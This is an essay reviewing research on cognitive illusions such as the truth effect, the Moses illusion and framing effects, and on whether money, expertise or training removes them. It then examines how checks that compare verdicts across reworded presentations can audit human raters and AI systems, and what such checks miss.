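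Money was a weaker incentive in this experiment than it looks. Participants knew little about the statements and got only 52% right even at the highest stakes, so trying harder could not have helped them much. The truth effect also cost them little, because half of the repeated statements were true. Someone who says "true" more often to repeated statements gains on the true ones roughly what they lose on the false ones. The experiment shows that paying people to be accurate doesn't remove this habit, but it didn't test what they would do if the habit lost them a lot of money.

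### What a wrong question leaves behind

Repetition can also damage the knowledge that an auditor relies on. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, asked people distorted questions like the one about Moses and the Ark and later tested their memory for the facts. People who failed to notice an error remembered the fact less well. They caught more errors when errors were more common, so someone checking mostly correct material may miss more of them.

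Strong prior knowledge does not prevent this kind of harm. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, people answered general-knowledge questions and two weeks later read stories containing errors, such as the claim that Franklin invented the light bulb. On a later test they repeated some of those errors, even on questions they had first answered correctly with the highest confidence. They were as likely to pick up an error when they had known the answer as when they hadn't.

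A rater who has missed the wrong name in one version of a question may therefore know less when they see the next version. An auditor can test the rater's knowledge beforehand to distinguish this loss from facts the rater never knew. But the test also reminds the rater of the relevant fact, which may make the audit easier than the work it is supposed to represent.

### Asking the same rater twice

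An invariance check presents an item several times, but the verdicts may not be separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a rater has no idea whether a claim is true and calls it true half the time. If the verdicts were independent, three in a row would all be "true" one time in eight. If the rater remembers the first verdict and repeats it, all three will be "true" one time in two, and the second and third add no information. In general, n verdicts with an average correlation of r between them carry about as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. For example, ten verdicts with an average correlation of 0.5 carry less information than two independent ones.

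Errors across presentations are correlated, and the truth effect also makes raters increasingly ready to say "true". Averaging over many presentations cancels random errors but not this bias. The bias can also mislead an auditor. If a rater rejects a claim in the first version and accepts it in the second, the auditor may attribute the change to the new wording when repetition caused it. If the rater keeps accepting the claim after that, the later verdicts will look like stable agreement.

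Rewording the claim is unlikely to prevent this. In the experiments that Ye and colleagues collected, the effect size was 0.63 when the second statement kept only the meaning of the first and 0.36 when it repeated the exact words, though the difference wasn't significant and only 16 effect sizes came from reworded statements. Repeating just the question may be enough. In one experiment in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (2026), 81 people judged one-word answers to a mix of new and previously seen questions. They were more inclined to call an answer true when they had seen the question before, even though this did not change how quickly they gathered evidence about the answer.

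The size of the bias in a real audit is uncertain. Raters judge accuracy the first time they see an item, and Ye and colleagues found that the truth effect shrinks to 0.10 in experiments that work this way, with a margin of error that includes zero. But that figure compares repeated statements with new ones. An earlier meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues also measured how ratings of the same statement changed between the first and second showing, which is closer to what an auditor would observe, and found an increase of 0.39. Some of that increase may come from raters becoming more lenient about all statements, which a comparison with new statements would have removed, but this leniency would be just as misleading to an auditor who looks only at the repeated items.

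### Fresh raters, longer gaps and a better first look

The surest way to avoid carry-over is to show each version to different people. The auditor then can't see whether any one person changed their mind, only whether the groups disagree, and needs enough raters in each group to even out the considerable differences between them. In *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, De keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025) collected 108,600 judgments in two experiments, each with five sessions over 33 days, and found that some people are consistently more swayed by repetition than others. Even new raters may have met a popular falsehood dozens of times before the audit.

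In *The trajectory of truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr tested people immediately, after a day, after a week and after a month. The truth effect weakened as the gap between sessions grew but was present every time. Brashier and colleagues cite an experiment in which it appeared after three months.

There is better evidence for asking people to judge accuracy when they first see a claim, and some of it comes from people whose work resembles a rater's. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, worked with a company that reviews posts for technology platforms. In the first experiment, 199 moderators rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were, did another task, and then judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true and 45.3% of the new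 ones. The effect is small, but it came from a single exposure, and moderators may see the same false claim many times. In a second experiment with 239 moderators, repetition did not have this effect on false headlines for those who rated accuracy from the start. The same was true of large samples of the public in India and the Philippines. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, report that judging accuracy at first exposure also works for advertising claims.

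An accuracy prompt is easy to add, and a rater whose first task is to give a verdict has in effect already had one. But its protection may not last. Brashier and colleagues still found a benefit after two days, whereas Ye and colleagues conclude that it fades at about two days. An auditor who spaces out the sessions to weaken the effect of repetition may therefore lose the benefit of the prompt. The prompt works by getting people to use what they know, so it helps least with claims that raters can't check from memory. For those claims, it is safer to pay for raters who haven't seen them before.

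## Do money, expertise or training remove these errors?

Economists often suspect that people make such errors only because little depends on the answer. In 1986, the economist Richard Thaler stated the objection as "If the stakes are large enough, people will get it right," and added that this was a claim to be tested. The bonuses of up to €12 barely reduced the Moses illusion, but this doesn't rule out an effect of larger stakes, because most students can do without €12.

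### A month's income for the right answer

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested 1,236 students in Nairobi. Each student first answered two questions of one kind for a flat fee, then two of another kind for a bonus. Depending on the session, a correct answer could earn either 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30), a normal laboratory bonus, or 13,000 shillings ($130), more than the typical student's monthly income of 12,000 shillings.

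Some students solved the bat-and-ball problem, with prices in shillings, and a puzzle about nurses that has the same kind of tempting wrong answer. Others solved two matching problems, one about how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer and one about car accidents. They received one of these in percentages and the other in counts with a diagram.

A third group did the Wason selection task, which tests whether people can reason about possibilities they can't see. Four cards show a 3, an 8, green and brown, and a friend claims that every card with an even number on one side is green on the other. The cards to turn over are the 8 and the brown one, because only an even number paired with brown would prove the friend wrong. Many people turn over the green card, which can't prove the friend wrong. The students also did a version with the same logic, in which they decided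 which customers to check in a bar where drinkers of alcohol must be at least 18. The customers were a beer drinker, a soda drinker, a 16-year-old and a 25-year-old.

| Task | Correct, $1.30 bonus | Correct, $130 bonus | Extra time with the large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat-and-ball and nurses puzzles | 38% | 48% | 35% |
| Base rates in percentages | 11% | 8% | 47% |
| Base rates in counts | 25% | 33% | 52% |
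| Wason task with numbers and colours | 19% | 14% | 30% |
| Wason task with drinkers in a bar | 59% | 62% | 28% |

Only the gain on the two puzzles was statistically significant. The data rule out gains of more than 4 percentage points for base rates in percentages and more than 3 for the Wason task with colours. For base rates in counts, a gain of up to 18 points remains possible.

The remaining students did an anchoring task, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. They used their phone number and year of birth to produce a number of about 20 or about 80. They then judged, for example, whether light takes more or fewer minutes than this number to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and gave their own estimate. Students with the higher number gave estimates about 30 points higher, whichever bonus they could win.

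The large bonus did make students try harder. They spent about 40% longer on the problems than students with the small bonus, who had spent no longer than they did for a flat fee. But among students with the same incentive, an extra minute on a problem was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of solving it. Enke and colleagues infer that avoiding most of these errors requires looking at the problem differently, which people can't readily do just by trying harder. The two puzzles are easier in this respect, because a person can disprove the lure with a simple sum.

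Making the problem easier helped far more than money did. When the bonus was small, replacing the colours with drinkers raised the share of correct answers from 19% to 59%, and replacing percentages with counts and a diagram raised the share from 11% to 25%.

The result surprised specialists. 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students had predicted that performance would improve by about 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one. The students who took part were overconfident too. They got most of their answers to the two puzzles wrong, yet rated their confidence in them at 6.2 out of 7 on average, and this hardly varied with the bonus. People who are already sure of an answer have little reason to look for another, even for a large bonus.

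The experiment measured what people can do alone in one sitting. Outside the experiment, someone with a month's income at risk could also ask a colleague or look up the method. That might well work, but it would work by supplying knowledge the person lacked.

### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, found that the order in which moral dilemmas were presented influenced philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. Philosophers are a good test of whether expertise helps, because they are trained to ask whether two cases differ in any way that matters.

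The best-known of these dilemmas is the trolley problem. A runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can save them by flipping a switch that sends it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In another version, the only way to save the five is to push someone into the boxcar's path. People were more likely to judge the two acts alike if they read about the pushing first. The order changed verdicts on the switch more than verdicts on the pushing, so some people may have condemned the pushing and then felt bound to condemn the switch. The order even affected how many philosophers later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means to an end is worse than killing them as a side effect.

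In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. To encourage reflection, the researchers made half the participants wait at least 15 seconds before judging each case, and asked them to use the time to consider arguments for and against their first view and how they would respond if someone described the case differently.

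The participants also chose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read the same options described in terms of deaths, so the certain programme meant 600 deaths. People tend to prefer the certain programme when the options are described as lives saved and the gamble when they are described as deaths.

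Both order and wording had substantial effects on the philosophers, who were no less susceptible than the other academics. The enforced delay of fifteen seconds did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who knew the trolley problem or the research on framing, who said they already had a stable opinion, or who claimed expertise on the issues in question. Fifteen seconds is a short time to think about a moral dilemma, but that matters less for people who had settled on an opinion before the experiment.

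These dilemmas have no undisputed right answer, so nobody can show that a particular philosopher's verdict is wrong. The error is that verdicts change with the wording, even though saving 200 of 800 people and letting 600 of them die are the same outcome. The error therefore persists in the answers people give, not merely as the pull of an answer they reject.

Other evidence on experts is mixed. Schwitzgebel and Cushman review findings that intelligence analysts showed larger framing effects than students did, and that a 40-hour course in formal logic did not improve performance on the Wason task. But philosophers outperform other people on the Cognitive Reflection Test, and experts' knowledge partly protects them from the Moses illusion. Knowing about framing effects is less useful, because a philosopher who knows about them may still not know which programme to choose.

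### Right answers that come slowly

Learning science can correct a person's answer without removing the idea that led to the wrong one. Before they are taught science, children develop their own theories of the world, such as that only things that move are alive and that air is empty space. Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, tested whether such theories still affect people decades later.

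Researchers asked 104 students and 48 older adults, whose average age was 65, to judge 200 statements true or false as quickly as possible. Half of the statements fitted both science and intuition, such as "the moon revolves around the Earth". In the other half, science and intuition conflicted, as in "the Earth revolves around the sun". The researchers matched the statements for length and complexity, and measured speed only on correct answers.

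Counterintuitive statements took students 0.36 seconds longer and older adults 0.69 seconds longer. Older people answered everything more slowly, which probably explains some of the difference, but their delay was also proportionally longer (about 15% compared with 10%). The delay was no shorter after forty more years of knowing that the Earth goes round the sun.

Twenty-one of the older adults were professors, ten of them in the sciences. The science professors took 0.46 seconds longer to answer counterintuitive statements than intuitive ones, compared with 0.82 seconds for humanities professors and 0.72 for the other older adults. Shtulman and Harrington treat the three delays as comparable because the differences weren't statistically significant. With only ten scientists, however, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit of expertise. The statements also ranged from astronomy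 to genetics, and Shtulman and Young point out that most were outside any one scientist's field.

The delays come from people who answered correctly, so they show only that the intuitive answer still had a pull. People also still gave some wrong answers. Science professors were 9 percentage points less accurate on counterintuitive statements than on intuitive ones, compared with 13 points for humanities professors and 20 for the other older adults. Professional knowledge clearly reduced these errors, but its effect on the pull is much less certain.

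People who know the science may still have to suppress the older idea. Shtulman and Harrington cite an experiment in which physicists under time pressure accepted explanations like the claim that the sun makes light so that plants can photosynthesize. Even without time pressure, people with Alzheimer's disease accept more such explanations than healthy people of the same age, which suggests that they had kept the childhood theory all along. Everyday experience may also help these theories persist, since the sun looks as if it moves and people still talk about sunrise and sunset.

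A few minutes of teaching can correct people's answers without weakening the intuition that misleads them. Shtulman and Young gave 138 students a seven-minute tutorial on either life or matter. It explained the scientific principles and refuted common misconceptions, for instance by pointing out that algae are alive although they don't seem to move by themselves. Accuracy on counterintuitive statements about the topic rose from 81% to 92%. The students also answered faster, but they sped up about as much on the topic they hadn't studied, so the gain in speed came from practice with the task, and the tutorial itself hadn't made the right answers easier to reach.

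### Explaining the solution

Teaching also helps people solve reasoning problems, and it helps more than any hint or warning. In *From bias to sound intuiting*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021) gave the bat-and-ball problem to 104 people who didn't already know the answer, then had them read a short explanation. It gave the answer as 5 cents and added up the prices to show why 5 cents is right and 10 cents is wrong. It contained no algebra and did not tell anyone that they had made a mistake. Before reading it, 21% had solved the original problem. After reading it, 68% solved a new one about a banana and an apple.

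The researchers then ran two experiments in which people gave a quick first answer to each problem and then a considered second one. In the experiment with more training, people answered four standard problems, read explanations of three others, and then answered six more with new objects and quantities. An untrained group answered the same problems without the explanations.

In *Debiasing System 1*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to base rates and to problems like the one about Linda. In a typical base-rate problem, a group contains 996 businessmen and 4 firemen, and people must say whether a brave person drawn from it at random is more likely to be a businessman or a fireman. Businessmen outnumber firemen by 249 to 1, so "fireman" would be the better answer only if bravery were more than 249 times as common among firemen. In one problem like Linda's, people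 read that Emery studied robotics and likes AI, and many judge that Emery is more likely to be a cashier and a computer hacker than to be a cashier.

Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Adieu Bias*, combined all three kinds of problem in one session with 147 French speakers.

| Problem | Trained people's first answers correct, before and after | Trained people's final answers correct, before and after | Wrong throughout, trained and untrained people |
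|---|---|---|---|
| Bat-and-ball (2021) | 8%, 54% | 15%, 63% | 32%, 86% |
| Base rates (2022) | 27%, 75% | 54%, 86% | 12%, 20% |
| Like Linda's (2022) | 16%, 60% | 5%, 63% | 35%, 91% |
| All three, in French (2024) | 38%, 83% | 52%, 84% | 16%, 56% |

The last column counts people whose answers were wrong, or mostly wrong, both before and after the stage at which trained people read the explanations. About a third of trained people were in this group on the bat-and-ball problem and on problems like Linda's. When they read two explanations of the bat-and-ball problem instead of three, 44% were. The French results look better partly because the volunteers did better to begin with. Of the 147 volunteers, 92% had a university degree and 95 had seen the bat-and-ball problem before, although leaving out those 95 did not change the conclusions.

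People who stayed wrong after training may still have learned to doubt themselves, at least briefly. Before the larger bat-and-ball training, confidence in wrong first answers was 5 points below confidence in correct answers to control problems. After training, it was 30 points below, but the gap was only 11 points when people had time to think. An auditor who hoped to find the remaining errors by asking people how sure they were might do better to ask before they had thought it over.

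Some of the benefit of training lasted two months. Depending on the experiment, between 68% and 89% of the trained people returned then and solved new problems before any more training. On final answers, they had kept about four-fifths of their gain on base rates, nearly three-quarters on the bat-and-ball problem and half on problems like Linda's, where accuracy had gone from 5% to 63% and then down to 34%. Those who returned had not done better at the start than those who stayed away, so the results don't simply reflect who came back. Another round of explanations restored what people had lost, but it did not reliably raise the accuracy of final answers above its level after the first round.

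### What carries over to other problems

People who learned to solve one kind of problem did no better on the others. Bat-and-ball training did not help with a question about overtaking the runner in second place (the tempting answer is first place, but the correct answer is second). It did not even help with simple sums about forks and knives. Training on base rates did not help with problems like Linda's, or vice versa.

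An advantage of this narrowness is that people continued to do well on the control problems, where the obvious answer is correct. If they had merely learned to distrust whatever came to mind first, they would have started to fail these problems. In the experiments on the Moses illusion, the hard-to-read script seemed to lower accuracy on sound questions, but an explanation can reduce an error without this side effect.

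People can solve the bat-and-ball problem by rote if they halve the answer that comes to mind. To test whether trained people did this, Boissin and colleagues asked for the price of one ball when a bat and two balls cost $2.60 together and the bat costs $2 more than the two balls combined. The correct answer is 15 cents. The answer that comes to mind is 60 cents, and halving it gives 30 cents, which is the price of both balls. Training raised correct final answers from 15% to about 42%, while untrained people improved by 8 points. The people who answered "30 cents" more often after training were mainly those who had not learned to solve the standard problem either.

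Many trained people had therefore understood more than a trick, but 42% is well below the 63% who were right on the standard version. Some people may have made mistakes with the extra division, and some may have learned a procedure that worked only for one bat and one ball. Of the 32 trained people who got the last standard problem right, 22 correctly justified their answer when asked.

The base-rate problems are an even weaker test of understanding. The right answer to every problem, including the control problems, is the larger group. A person who learned only to pick the larger group would score 100%, but could not work out that a positive test means a 41% chance of illness. The high scores after training show that people stopped following the stereotype, but not that they learned to combine a base rate with other evidence.

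Boissin and colleagues suggest making up for the lack of transfer with a set of five-minute lessons, one for each kind of problem people often face. But people can only write lessons for errors they already know about. A short lesson also wouldn't prevent the Moses illusion, because noticing each wrong name takes different knowledge.

### Did people acquire a new intuition?

Wim De Neys, a co-author of all three training studies, and his colleagues argue from these results that many good reasoners have the right answer from the outset, and that others can acquire the same intuition. The usual view is that people who solve the bat-and-ball problem first think of 10 cents and then correct it. After the larger bat-and-ball training, people's first and final answers were both correct on 52% of trials, and they corrected a wrong first answer on only 10%.

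Before training, only 5% to 12% of first answers to the bat-and-ball problem were correct in each group across the two experiments that used the two-response method. The few people who solved the problem often reached the right answer early, but that doesn't make sound intuition common in the population. The base-rate problems are more favourable to De Neys, since 27% to 40% of first answers were correct before training, but some of those could have been guesses because there were only two options.

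Meyer's objection is that people with quick right answers may just be applying a method they already know. It is stronger after training, because the experimenters have just explained the method. Boissin and colleagues argue that eight seconds leaves little time for deliberation, since people normally need more than 30 seconds to solve the problem. But that figure comes from people who had to find the solution themselves. Someone who already knows it only has to subtract 100 from 150 and halve the result. They might manage that in eight seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses, so the deadline is a weaker safeguard against deliberation after training than before it.

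Researchers also disagree about why people fail. Boissin and colleagues reason that nobody could learn algebra from nothing in five minutes, so people must already have had the knowledge and only needed a reminder of how to use it. Meyer and Frederick are more pessimistic. They report in their abstract that "the erroneous intuition often survives whatever further reflection can be induced" (quoted in *Where the lizardmen meet the field of dreams*, 2023).

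These findings are compatible, because reflection and instruction are different remedies. Explaining the solution raised correct answers by 34 and 47 points in the two training experiments, well above the gain from Meyer and Frederick's hint that 10 cents is wrong. The samples differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some of the people Meyer and Frederick call hopeless could solve the problem if shown how. This doesn't mean they already had the knowledge, because a worked example can teach a missing step as well as recall a forgotten one, and a person can copy it without knowing much algebra.

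The people who failed to learn from the first training are the best test of De Neys's more hopeful view. Nine of them returned after two months for another round of bat-and-ball training. They were still mostly wrong before the second round, but afterward they gave the right final answer on about 41% of the standard problems. Nine people are too few to establish how many of the rest would eventually learn, but their improvement is a reason not to conclude that someone who fails to learn from one round of training can't learn at all.

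## What does a check across presentations catch, and what does it miss?

Teaching raters to avoid an error works only for errors that someone has already identified. To look for others, an auditor can show a rater the same item in several ways and see whether the verdict changes. Let x be an item, such as an AI system's answer to a question, and let P be the set of presentations the auditor tries. J(x, p) is the rater's verdict on x under presentation p, and T(x) is the true answer. The invariance check flags x if P contains two presentations, p and q, for which

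J(x, p) ≠ J(x, q)

The auditor can apply this rule without ground truth because T(x) does not appear in it. If the true answer is the same under every presentation, a rater who gives two different verdicts must be wrong at least once. Identical verdicts, however, may all be right or all be wrong.

| | Verdict stays the same | Verdict changes |
|---|---|---|
| First verdict right | Passes, as it should | Flagged (a false alarm) |
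| First verdict wrong | Passes (a framing-robust error) | Flagged (a fragile error) |

In Raoelison and De Neys's experiment with 50 reworded bat-and-ball problems, the check would pass anyone who fell for the lure every time. It would flag the ten people who worked out the solution partway through, because their later answers came from a different method than their first ones.

The closest thing to a measured version of this table comes from a study of language models. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave 16 open models different versions of multiple-choice questions. They shuffled the options or the worked examples for most question sets and reworded the text for the others. They called an answer stable if two randomly chosen versions would produce the same choice at least 80% of the time. The models' accuracy was between 25% and 30% on both TruthfulQA,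 a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, and Med-HALT, a set of medical questions. Most of the errors on TruthfulQA were stable, whereas far more of the answers on Med-HALT changed with the prompt. A check across presentations would therefore miss most of the errors on questions with a popular wrong answer, which are the questions that most resemble cognitive illusions.

Ganesh and colleagues also tested four standard scores for detecting errors. On TruthfulQA, none differed significantly between right and wrong answers, but all four differed between stable and unstable ones.

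### A worked audit

Suppose raters have approved 1,000 outputs of an AI system, and 100 of these are wrong. Eighty of the errors are fragile and 20 are framing-robust. An ideal audit would flag all 80 fragile errors and no other outputs. In practice, an auditor may be able to test each item in only some of the presentations, and raters sometimes change a verdict through carelessness. Assume, using rates invented for illustration, that the audit flags 90% of the fragile errors, 5% of the robust ones and 10% of the sound outputs.

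| | Before the audit | Flagged | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile errors | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Framing-robust errors | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| Sound outputs | 900 | 90 | 810 |
| Total | 1,000 | 163 | 837 |

If the auditor withdraws every flagged output, the number of errors falls from 100 to 27, and the share of outputs that are wrong falls from 10% to about 3%. The number of framing-robust errors does not increase, but their share of the remaining errors rises from 20% to 70% because most of the fragile errors are gone.

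Rejecting all 163 flagged outputs would discard 90 sound ones, unless someone can look up the answers to the flagged items. That person would find 73 errors among them, compared with about 16 in a random sample of the same size.

Repeating the audit on the remaining outputs would achieve much less. At the same rates, it would remove about eight more errors and 81 more sound outputs. It would probably remove fewer errors than that, because the fragile errors that survived the first audit are probably harder to catch than the ones it caught.

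The number of flags is also a poor guide to how many robust errors there are. With F fragile errors and R robust ones among the 1,000 outputs, the expected number of flags is

0.9F + 0.05R + 0.1(1,000 − F − R) = 100 + 0.8F − 0.05R

This comes to 163 both with 80 fragile and 20 robust errors and with 95 fragile and 260 robust errors, although the second case has 355 wrong outputs instead of 100. An auditor who knew all three rates exactly still couldn't tell these cases apart by counting flags.

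### When is it still the same question?

The check assumes that the true answer is the same under every presentation. Some of the most effective changes in the experiments break this assumption or satisfy it only by luck. For example, people who fail to notice that "Moses" is the wrong name in the question about the Ark do notice when the name is "Nixon". A rater who accepts the first version and rejects the second has made a mistake, but an auditor can know this only by already knowing that Moses is wrong. If the original question had named Noah, changing the name to Nixon would have made a sound question false, and the rater would have been right to change their verdict.

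Even ordinary rewording can change a question. Software engineers know this problem from metamorphic testing, which checks a program by comparing its outputs on related inputs when the correct output is unknown. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), researchers checked 937 apparent failures by hand and found that only about 60% were real. The method was still useful, because it caught 11% of the failures that conventional tests with labelled answers had missed. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports about 560,000 such tests on three language models, with an average failure rate of 18% and a rate of up to 80% for one kind of change. It lists several causes of false alarms, including misspellings that produce a different word, paraphrases that shift the meaning, and differing outputs that are both acceptable.

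Psychologists disagree about equivalence for the same reason. Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, objects that researchers often assume without good grounds that the two descriptions in a framing experiment mean the same. In Tversky and Kahneman's original disease problem, which has 600 people at risk instead of 800, the certain programme is described either as saving 200 people or as letting 400 die. Someone who reads these numbers as minimums will think that at least 200 people survive under the first description and at most 200 under the second, and so has a good reason to prefer the first. Mandel concludes that where the descriptions are not equivalent, a change of preference shows nothing about whether people are rational.

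Some presentations also require the auditor to know where the error is, such as giving the hint "10 cents is not the answer" or printing MOSES in capitals. Such hints helped more than general warnings on the bat-and-ball problem, so an auditor who does not already know where the error is cannot achieve as much as the experiments suggest.

Such an auditor could tell raters that every verdict was wrong, including the correct ones. This would probably lead raters to abandon some wrong verdicts, but those who defer to the auditor would abandon correct ones too, so the flags would partly measure deference.

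### One rater or many

A comparison between groups can hide changes in individuals. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters approve an output in one version and 60 approve it in another. The average hasn't moved, but 20 raters may have switched from approval to rejection while another 20 switched the other way. In general,

share approving version A − share approving version B = share who approve only A − share who approve only B

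A gap of 10 percentage points between the versions means that at least 10% of raters would change their verdict, but the true figure could be much higher.

A language model can change many of its answers while its overall accuracy barely changes. One of the models that Ganesh and colleagues tested, a chat version of Llama 2, answered about 35% of the medical questions correctly, and this figure varied by less than half a percentage point between versions of the questions. Yet shuffling the options changed its answer to about 60% of them. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that grade other systems' outputs, compares each judge's verdicts with its own earlier ones because average accuracy would miss verdicts that flip in opposite directions and cancel out.

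With people, it is harder to observe whether an individual's answer changes between versions without causing or preventing the change. If different raters see each version, the results show only how the groups differ. If the same raters see both, some will notice the connection and make their answers match. In one framing experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking were swayed as much as anyone else by the first version they saw, but they were more consistent when they later saw the other. A check on these people alone would accept answers that the first wording had determined.

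An auditor can avoid some of this by showing every rater both versions in random order. The first verdicts then give a fair comparison between the groups that saw each version first, and the second verdicts show which raters changed their minds. Neither comparison detects an error that both versions produce in the same people.

### Which verdict was right?

When a check flags conflicting verdicts, the flag alone doesn't show an auditor without ground truth which one was wrong. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. An AI system gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. Every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%, so at least one forecast must be wrong. Averaging the forecasts makes both 0.45. This improves both if the true chances are 0.50 and 0.40, but if they are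 0.40 and 0.30, it makes the first forecast wrong when it had been correct.

Taking the majority verdict is no safer when most of the presentations contain the same lure. If a rater approves the lure in four versions of the bat-and-ball problem and rejects it in a fifth, where the objects make the price look absurd, the majority verdict is wrong.

Yuan and colleagues measured how removing such contradictions affects forecast accuracy. They started with forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which could search the web. A language model with no special training for the task removed every contradiction they tested for, but the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, got 4% worse. They then trained a model to reconcile related forecasts after reading the reasoning behind each one. This cut the measures of contradiction by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. When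 the model could not see the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%.

The reasons behind two conflicting verdicts may therefore help an auditor choose between them. But the researchers trained their model on questions with known outcomes, so the method still needs some ground truth, even if not for the question at hand.

A verdict that doesn't change is uncertain in a different way, because a stable error looks just like a stable value. Economists face this problem when they try to infer what people want from what they choose. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) sets out assumptions under which they can do this even though some choices vary with arbitrary features of the situation. One approach is to trust the choices of people who pick the same option under every frame, which seems reasonable for a choice between two ice creams.

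Treating a consistent choice as a preference is less reasonable for the voting problem that Esponda and colleagues used. Someone who voted for the safe $6 however the researchers described the options would seem to dislike risk to an observer who saw only the votes. But that vote was a mistake, because the other vote could never have paid less.

Judgments can be consistent and still often be wrong. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), researchers checked one set of human comparisons for contradictions, such as preferring A to B and also B to A. They found none, but only 60% of the judgments in the test set were correct.

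A person may also give consistent verdicts by answering a different question from the one asked. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) describes methods for getting a language model to label statements without showing it any correct labels. When the researchers asked which political statements were factually correct, all but one of the methods gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. This resembles Kahneman and Frederick's attribute substitution. A person who judged statements by political leaning would pass an invariance check as long as every version kept the political content.

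### When a changed verdict is reasonable

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that, for some choices, a changed verdict is not a sign of error. One of his examples is Shakespeare's Macbeth, who would rather seize the throne than back down, and would rather back down than murder his king. Macbeth knows that seizing the throne and murdering the king are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical and thinks they can be appropriate, because each description draws attention to a genuine reason, Macbeth's ambition in one case and his duty to the king in the other.

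Several philosophers and psychologists replied to Bermúdez in 2022. *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality* argues that because people like Macbeth know that both descriptions fit the same outcome, they can't treat the descriptions as separate things to choose between. Weisel and Zultan, in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, think that Bermúdez confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of an outcome. Macbeth likes one aspect of the act and dislikes another, as people do with most hard decisions. Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, similarly argues that Macbeth prefers the throne only if other things are equal, which they are not when the throne requires a murder.

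These replies seem right about Macbeth, who has to kill the king or spare him, whatever he calls the act. But some framing effects may be reasonable on other grounds. *Framing provides reasons* (Levy, 2022) argues that a description can carry implicit testimony. A doctor who describes an operation by its survival rate may be hinting that it is a good idea, and a patient who trusts the doctor can sensibly take the hint. An auditor who writes two versions to test a rater isn't hinting at anything, but the rater doesn't know that.

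Sher and McKenzie point out in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects* that the demand for invariance presupposes complete preferences, meaning that a person already has a settled ranking of the options. Someone without such a ranking may have to work out an answer from whatever considerations the description brings to mind. This could explain some of the order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found among philosophers. But philosophers who said they had a stable opinion were just as susceptible, which fits this explanation less well unless they were mistaken about how settled their opinions were.

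The dispute continues in Dohrn's *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, which separates Bermúdez's claim that people have such preferences from the claim that the preferences are rational. An auditor has reason to care about the first claim even if the second is false, because a rater with quasi-cyclical preferences would still be flagged after any factual errors were corrected.

These arguments apply when a rater judges whether a reply is kind, fair or appropriate. They don't defend an answer of 10 cents, because the ball costs 5 cents however the problem is described. But a rater might approve a blunt reply to a patient when asked whether it is honest, and reject it when asked whether it is considerate. The flag then marks a conflict between two standards, and somebody has to decide how much weight each deserves.

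Frisch distinguishes true framing effects, in which the difference between the versions is irrelevant to the decision, from pseudo framing effects, in which it matters. To tell them apart, an auditor can show the rater both versions and ask whether the difference should matter. If the rater says it shouldn't, at least one of the verdicts was a mistake by the rater's own standards.

### Checks on AI systems

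Researchers have applied consistency checks mainly to AI systems whose answers people cannot easily verify. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) generalized the idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. If several questions are related in a known way, their true answers must be related too, even when nobody knows those answers. For instance, Argentina can't have been more likely to win the 2026 World Cup than to survive its group stage. In the simplest case, the invariance check, the questions are equivalent, so the answers must be equal.

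Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't affect who should win. The program rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In 20% of 200,000 such positions, its ratings differed by more than 0.05 between versions of the same board, and in 0.09% they differed by more than 0.5. With the program at a stronger setting, an evolutionary search for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many large discrepancies as random sampling.

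The checks found more frequent errors in language models. When the researchers reworded questions about future events, GPT-4's forecasts differed by more than 20 percentage points for about one question in eight. In another test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. For 78 of them, it refused bail based on the original criminal record but granted it when the researchers made the record worse.

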